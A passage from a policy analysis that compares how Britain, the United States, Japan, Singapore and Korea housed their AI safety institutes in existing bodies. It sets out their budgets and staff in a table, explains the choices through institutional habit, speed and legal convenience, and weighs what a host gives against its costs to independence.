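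None of the three governments housed its institute in its closest equivalent of NIST, which is a little more evidence that they were not trying to copy the American arrangement closely. NIST is above all a measurement laboratory. Japan's equivalent was AIST, which maintains the country's measurement standards and, like IPA, is affiliated with METI. Korea had the Korea Research Institute of Standards and Science. In Singapore, the closest match for NIST's work on AI was IMDA, which had built the tests.

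This is evidence that the three did not closely copy the American choice of host, but they may have copied it more loosely. NIST also writes widely used cybersecurity guidance, and in that field IPA is a reasonable Japanese counterpart. A minister who had noticed only that the Americans used an existing technical agency could have thought IPA, ETRI or a university centre similar enough.

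## Money, staff, speed and administrative habit

If Japan, Singapore and Korea could not afford new agencies, their institutes should have much smaller budgets than the British and American ones. Most published figures are consistent with this, but they cover different periods and kinds of spending, which makes the size of the gap easy to misjudge.

### Five institutes side by side

In this table, "unknown" means that there seems to be no public figure.

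| | Britain | United States | Japan | Singapore | Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | A ministry (DSIT, then the Cabinet Office) | NIST | IPA | Nanyang Technological University, through the DTC | ETRI |
| Supervising ministry | Same as host | Department of Commerce | METI and the Digital Agency; the Cabinet Office runs the council that sets policy | Digital ministry, through IMDA | Ministry of Science and ICT |
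| Legal basis of its own | None | None at founding | None; under discussion in late 2026 | None | None at opening; AI Basic Act since January 2026 |
| Political decision to opening | About a week (2023), using a taskforce six months old | About three months (November 2023 to February 2024) | Eight weeks (December 2023 to February 2024) | Same day (May 2024), using a centre two years old | Six months (May to November 2024) |
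| Early staff | About 130 (late 2024) | 12 to 30 (2024) | 25 or 26 (July 2024) | Unknown | 8 (November 2024) |
| Latest staff | About 200 (2026) | 34 (September 2026) | About 30 (March 2026) | Unknown | Total unknown; 7 in the evaluation office (September 2026) |
| Early money | £100 million, initial sum (2023) | $10 million (2024/25) | ¥380 million, one supplementary budget (fiscal 2024) | No new sum; the DTC had S$50 million for five years from 2022 | Unknown |
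| Latest money | £60 million (2026/27) | $10 million, or about $17 million by another count (2026) | ¥8.8 billion, one supplementary budget (fiscal 2025) | Unknown | 8.9 billion won (2026) |

The newest Korean figures come from Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party member of the National Assembly's science committee, who got them from the science ministry and the institute. According to *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026), the institute had 8.9 billion won for the year, about $6.4 million. Its evaluation office had seven people, one of whom worked on law and standards, which left six to test models. They had five servers with AI chips, two of them rented from a private cloud company.

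Lee's office put the American institute's budget at 23.2 billion won, about $17 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives a lower figure, $10 million a year, which matches the sum announced when the institute started. The higher figure may include money from elsewhere in NIST, but that is a guess.

### One comparison worked through

In April 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office compared J-AISI's ¥380 million with Britain's £100 million, which it converted to about ¥20 billion. Britain's figure is about 53 times as large, but that ratio means very little.

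The £100 million was the opening sum for a taskforce in April 2023, though Araujo and colleagues list it as "£100 million until 2030". It cannot have been the total until 2030, because DSIT's plans for research spending to 2029/30 give the institute £66 million in the first year they cover and £60 million in each of the next four, or £306 million over five years. If Britain had spread the £100 million over the seven financial years to 2030, it would have come to £14 million a year, and the ratio would have fallen to about 7.5 to 1.

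The two sums also covered different things. Part of the £100 million may never have reached the British institute, because two of the taskforce's three functions stayed in the ministry. The ¥380 million leaves out costs borne by IPA, RIKEN and the Japanese institute's other partners. Comparing the two figures therefore probably overstates the difference in funding between the institutes.

Comparing funding for roughly the same year is fairer. Parliament passed the ¥380 million late in 2024, so J-AISI would have spent most of it in 2025. Britain's £66 million, or ¥13.2 billion at the exchange rate in the Japanese slides, is about 35 times as much. For the following year, Britain's £60 million (¥12 billion) is 1.4 times Japan's ¥8.8 billion.

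Britain earmarked about 35 times as much as Japan for 2025 and a similar amount to Japan for 2026, but neither ratio measures what the two institutes could do. The 2026 figures don't show that J-AISI had almost caught up, because the Japanese sum was a one-off, much of it meant for contractors, while the British money comes every year.

No such ratio can be calculated for Singapore, because there is no public figure for the share of the DTC's money that goes to evaluating AI. Araujo and colleagues list the S$50 million for the whole DTC, an average of S$10 million a year, as "$37 million, setup funding in 2022". It is in the same column as the British and American sums, so a reader could easily mistake it for the institute's budget.

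The budget comparison is cleanest for Korea. Lee's office gave the British budget as 121.6 billion won (roughly £66 million), about 14 times Korea's 8.9 billion won. Both figures are annual. The staff comparison in the same article is much less fair. It sets Korea's six evaluators against 34 Americans and 31 Japanese, but those are totals for whole institutes, and the Japanese total includes part-timers and people who write guidelines. The closest British equivalent to the six Koreans is the more than 100 technical staff that the AI Security Institute reports. Even that ratio, about 17 to 1, leaves out any researchers in the Korean institute's other sections.

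### Too little money, too few specialists, or low priority

A government with "limited resources" may have little money, may have money but be unable to find people who know how to test AI, or may have both and prefer to use them on something else. All three lead to a small institute, but some are better reasons than others for putting it inside an existing body.

None of the three governments was short of money for AI. The economic package that included J-AISI's ¥8.8 billion had more than ¥400 billion for AI in total, as Prime Minister Takaichi told ministers in December 2025. Korea planned to spend 2.3 trillion won on AI research and development in 2026, more than double the year before, according to MLex's *South Korea sets sharp rise in 2026 R&D funding* (2025). Singapore had committed more than S$1 billion to public AI research and training. These sums date from after the governments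 chose their hosts, so they are only a rough guide to what was available in 2024. But 박 reported that Korea's science ministry was already spending 36 times as much on AI performance and infrastructure as on safety that year.

Japan's Cabinet Office has argued that Japan spends little on AI. Its slides from March 2026 include a chart of governments' AI investment between 2019 and 2023, with $10 billion each for Japan and Korea, $26 billion for Britain and $329 billion for the United States. The chart's main source is AIPRM, a company that sells tools for writing prompts. The American figure is about $66 billion a year, but the federal government was spending only a few billion dollars a year on AI research. The chart probably counts private investment as public money, so it is weak evidence that any of these governments spends little.

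One version of the money argument is sound. An independent body needs accounts, payroll, contracts, premises and computer systems whether it employs 30 people or 300. Even with IPA's support, J-AISI wanted three of its 13 secondees for planning, accounts, contracts, personnel and similar work. A separate agency of that size would have spent a large share of its budget on administration. This reason for using a host follows from the decision to have a small institute, and it would apply equally to a rich country that made the same decision.

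A shortage of specialists is better documented. J-AISI complained of it in two successive reports, and Korea's six evaluators had to cover hacking, biological risks and ways to bypass a model's safeguards. Park Ji-hwan, who runs the Korean company ThinkforBL, told 김 that the country had training programmes for AI, chips and security but none for people who check whether AI can be trusted. Park had a commercial reason to say this because his company sells such training, but his account is consistent with what the institutes report.

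A host helps more if it already employs the right people. The DTC did, at least for research. ETRI had AI researchers it could lend, but hardly any had experience of testing advanced models. Among the five Japanese public bodies, the main expertise in AI safety was in the research institutes, though IPA had security staff whose surveys covered AI. If the Japanese government had cared most about specialists, it would probably have chosen AIST, NII or RIKEN.

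Pay rules also count against this explanation. When the science minister announced that the Korean institute would open at ETRI, the government still capped researchers' pay at public laboratories, and it lifted the cap only five weeks later. In Japan, IPA's pay scale became an obstacle that the ruling party wanted to remove. A government choosing a host to attract scarce people would have looked at the host's salaries first. However, a new public agency would also have had to follow government pay rules, so it might have been no better.

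Low priority explains the small budgets best. In June 2025 the British government set aside £2 billion for its AI action plan, of which £240 million, or 12 per cent, was for the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. J-AISI's ¥8.8 billion is about 2 per cent of Japan's package, and the Korean institute's 8.9 billion won equals about 0.4 per cent of what the country planned to spend on AI research. The percentages are only roughly comparable because the totals cover different things, but that is unlikely to account for so wide a gap.

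Limited resources can explain why the Asian institutes were small, but they explain little about where governments put them, because rich and poor institutes alike began inside existing bodies. Britain gave its institute much more money than the Asian governments gave theirs and still ran it from inside a ministry. The United States gave its institute very little and put it in NIST. Germany has the largest economy in Europe, and its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an institute. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) report in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that it would start as a "virtual institution", with a nucleus drawn from the federal cybersecurity office and the network regulator.

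### The usual route

The rival explanation is that officials in all three countries did what they normally do with a new technical task. In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), the political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen distinguish several ways institutions change gradually. Reformers can replace old rules with new ones (displacement), add new rules beside the old (layering), or turn existing rules to a new purpose (conversion). Rules can also stay the same while their effects change because circumstances have changed (drift).

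Mahoney and Thelen argue that the outcome depends partly on whether opponents can block reform and on how much room the existing rules leave for interpretation. They expect layering where opponents are strong and the rules are tight, and conversion where opponents are weak and the rules are loose.

Japan and Korea added a unit to an existing body, which is layering. Singapore came closer to conversion, because the government gave an existing centre a new purpose, but the centre also kept its other research. Britain had also converted the safety-research part of its taskforce, as Markson reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023).

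The theory's conditions also fit fairly well. In Japan, ten ministries and agencies had an interest in AI safety, and creating a new agency would have required them to agree on who controlled it. In Korea, the opposition had a majority in the National Assembly in 2024, so President Yoon needed its votes for any new law but not for a new unit at ETRI. Singapore's government faces little opposition in parliament, and the DTC's remit of "trust technologies" was loose enough to include AI safety. However, the theory is flexible enough to fit almost any arrangement after the fact, so it is more useful for describing what the governments did than for proving why they did it.

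The law made it quicker in each country to put the institute inside an existing body than to create a new one. Japan's parliament has to pass a separate statute for each new incorporated administrative agency, which is IPA's legal form. Korea's law on government-funded science laboratories lists them by name, so parliament must amend it to add one, but an existing laboratory can add a unit without parliament's approval. Singapore needs an act of parliament to create a statutory board such as IMDA, but only a grant agreement with a university to set up a research centre.

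Using an existing body could save the months needed to set up a new agency. Japan's prime minister, Yoshihide Suga, ordered the creation of the Digital Agency in September 2020, and it opened a year later. Korea's government sent parliament a bill for a national space agency in April 2023 and opened the agency in May 2024. Singapore announced in January 2016 that it would merge two regulators into IMDA, which started work that October. These projects were much larger than an AI safety institute, so a small agency might have taken less time. But Kishida wanted an institute within weeks, which was too soon to pass a new statute.

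Earlier decisions are better evidence of habit than legal convenience is. Japan's ministries had often put new technical centres in bodies that answered to them. METI opened an AI research centre at AIST in 2015, and the education ministry opened its own at RIKEN the following year. METI also added an industrial cybersecurity centre to IPA in 2017 and a centre for designing shared digital systems in 2020. Before anyone proposed an AI safety institute, METI was already putting research in AIST, and training, coordination and standards for digital systems in IPA. An institute meant to coordinate and write guidance would have gone to IPA under that pattern.

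Korea also had a close precedent. In 2000 the government opened the National Security Research Institute, which works on cryptography and the protection of government networks, as an affiliate of ETRI. Singapore's government chose the National University of Singapore in 2017 to host AI Singapore, the national AI research programme, five years before it opened the DTC at another university.

Habit is hard to separate from speed and low cost, since officials probably got into the habit of using existing bodies because it was quick and cheap. The best test is a case where there was no hurry. Korea's AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024, provided for an AI policy centre as well as a safety institute. The centre opened only on 30 June 2026, and the science ministry put it inside the National Information Society Agency, an existing public body, as 강 (2026) reports in *인공지능정책센터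 출범…AI 정책·기술 지원 맡는다*. The ministry had a year and a half to arrange something else and still used an existing body.

Japan has a counter-example in ICETS, a new think tank on AI, quantum technology and other important fields. The Cabinet Office announced on 17 November 2026 that it had been formally established. 日本時事新聞's *内閣府の重要技術シンクタンク「ICETS」設立 AI・量子の動向を分析 理事長はコマツ会長* (2026) reports that ICETS is a general incorporated association and that its founders had applied to register it on 27 October. The chairman of Komatsu, a maker of construction machinery, heads its board. An association of this kind must be registered but does not need its own statute.

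Japan could therefore have created a separate legal body for AI safety without going to parliament. Officials may have thought an association unsuitable for an institute that borrows civil servants and deals with the police and the defence ministry, but nobody seems to have explained this in public. ICETS weakens the claim that a host was the only quick route more than the claim that it was the usual one.

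The ministries also stood to gain from using their own bodies. Because Japan's office was in IPA, METI supervised it and handled its funding, as METI's January 2026 plan for the supplementary budget still shows. If the office had gone to RIKEN, the education ministry would have had that role. Korea's science ministry kept its institute within the group of laboratories it was responsible for, and Singapore's IMDA designated a centre it was already helping to fund. There is no published record of ministries competing for any of the institutes, so self-interest is an inference, but each result suited the ministry or agency already leading on AI policy.

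### What a host gives and what it costs

The main advantage of a host is speed, and this seems to hold across countries. A German government spokesperson confirmed in early August 2026 that the nucleus was at work, about eight weeks after the National Security Council's decision. Kishida's institute also took eight weeks. Korea took six months even with a host, partly because officials were still deciding what the institute should do. A host can remove the legal delay, but not other delays such as this one.

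A host also brings whatever expertise it has, and makes a failed institute easier to close. In 2024 nobody knew whether AI safety institutes would last or what they would be useful for. If J-AISI had failed, the government could have closed an office and sent its staff back to their old jobs, whereas with a separate agency it would have had to deal with a statute, a board and employees with contracts.

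The same flexibility leaves an institute exposed. The American centre had three heads in 2026, including the current acting head. According to ABC News, the government hired a director in April and removed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the host institute now does both jobs. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. It has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political interference in its findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money. A law setting the director's term and requiring publication would not have prevented all of this, but the government would have had to break or change the law to remove the director early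 or stop publishing.

J-AISI and Singapore's institute each answer to two bodies, one that sets policy and one that pays the staff. This works while everyone agrees, but it slows things down when the institute wants something that one of the two bodies does not.

Borrowed staff help at the start but become a weakness later. Under the 2026 plan, secondees would make up almost a third of J-AISI's staff and soon return to their ministries. People learn to test AI models on the job, so J-AISI would lose some of that skill with every rotation.

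In September 2026 Lee Jeong-heon made the most direct criticism so far of the Korean arrangement. He argued that an institute attached to ETRI could not recruit enough specialists or evaluate AI independently, and asked for an amendment to the AI Basic Act to give it legal independence, its own budget and control over its staff. His published figures give him some support. An institute with 8.9 billion won a year should be able to pay for more than seven evaluators, unless most of the money goes on computing, contracts and other staff. Something besides money may therefore be limiting recruitment, but it could just as well be a shortage of specialists as ETRI's rules. The American centre has 34 people even though it is also part of a larger body.

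Lee's argument about independence is harder to dismiss. ETRI develops AI for Korean industry, IPA now supports AI companies financially, and METI's plan for J-AISI ultimately aims to increase private investment. Testers in these bodies may come under pressure to help industry. There is no public case of a host changing or suppressing an evaluation in any of the three countries. But J-AISI and Singapore's institute have mostly published guidance or tests of models already on the market, which have lower stakes for any one company than a decision to release a new product.

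Germany has the opposite problem because its two hosts are regulators. Companies may hesitate to show unreleased models to an agency that could later take action against them. According to Pralle and colleagues, German interest groups want the institute to be clearly separate from both hosts. The government has not settled the institute's permanent legal form. One option they discuss, partly because of pay and flexibility, is a limited company owned by the federal government. It would have its own contracts and budget and would not be a regulator.

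Starting inside existing bodies and choosing the legal form later looks like a sensible compromise, but Japan's experience suggests that the second step is the difficult one. The Japanese government started in much the same way and still has not made the legal change it needs for joint supervision of J-AISI.
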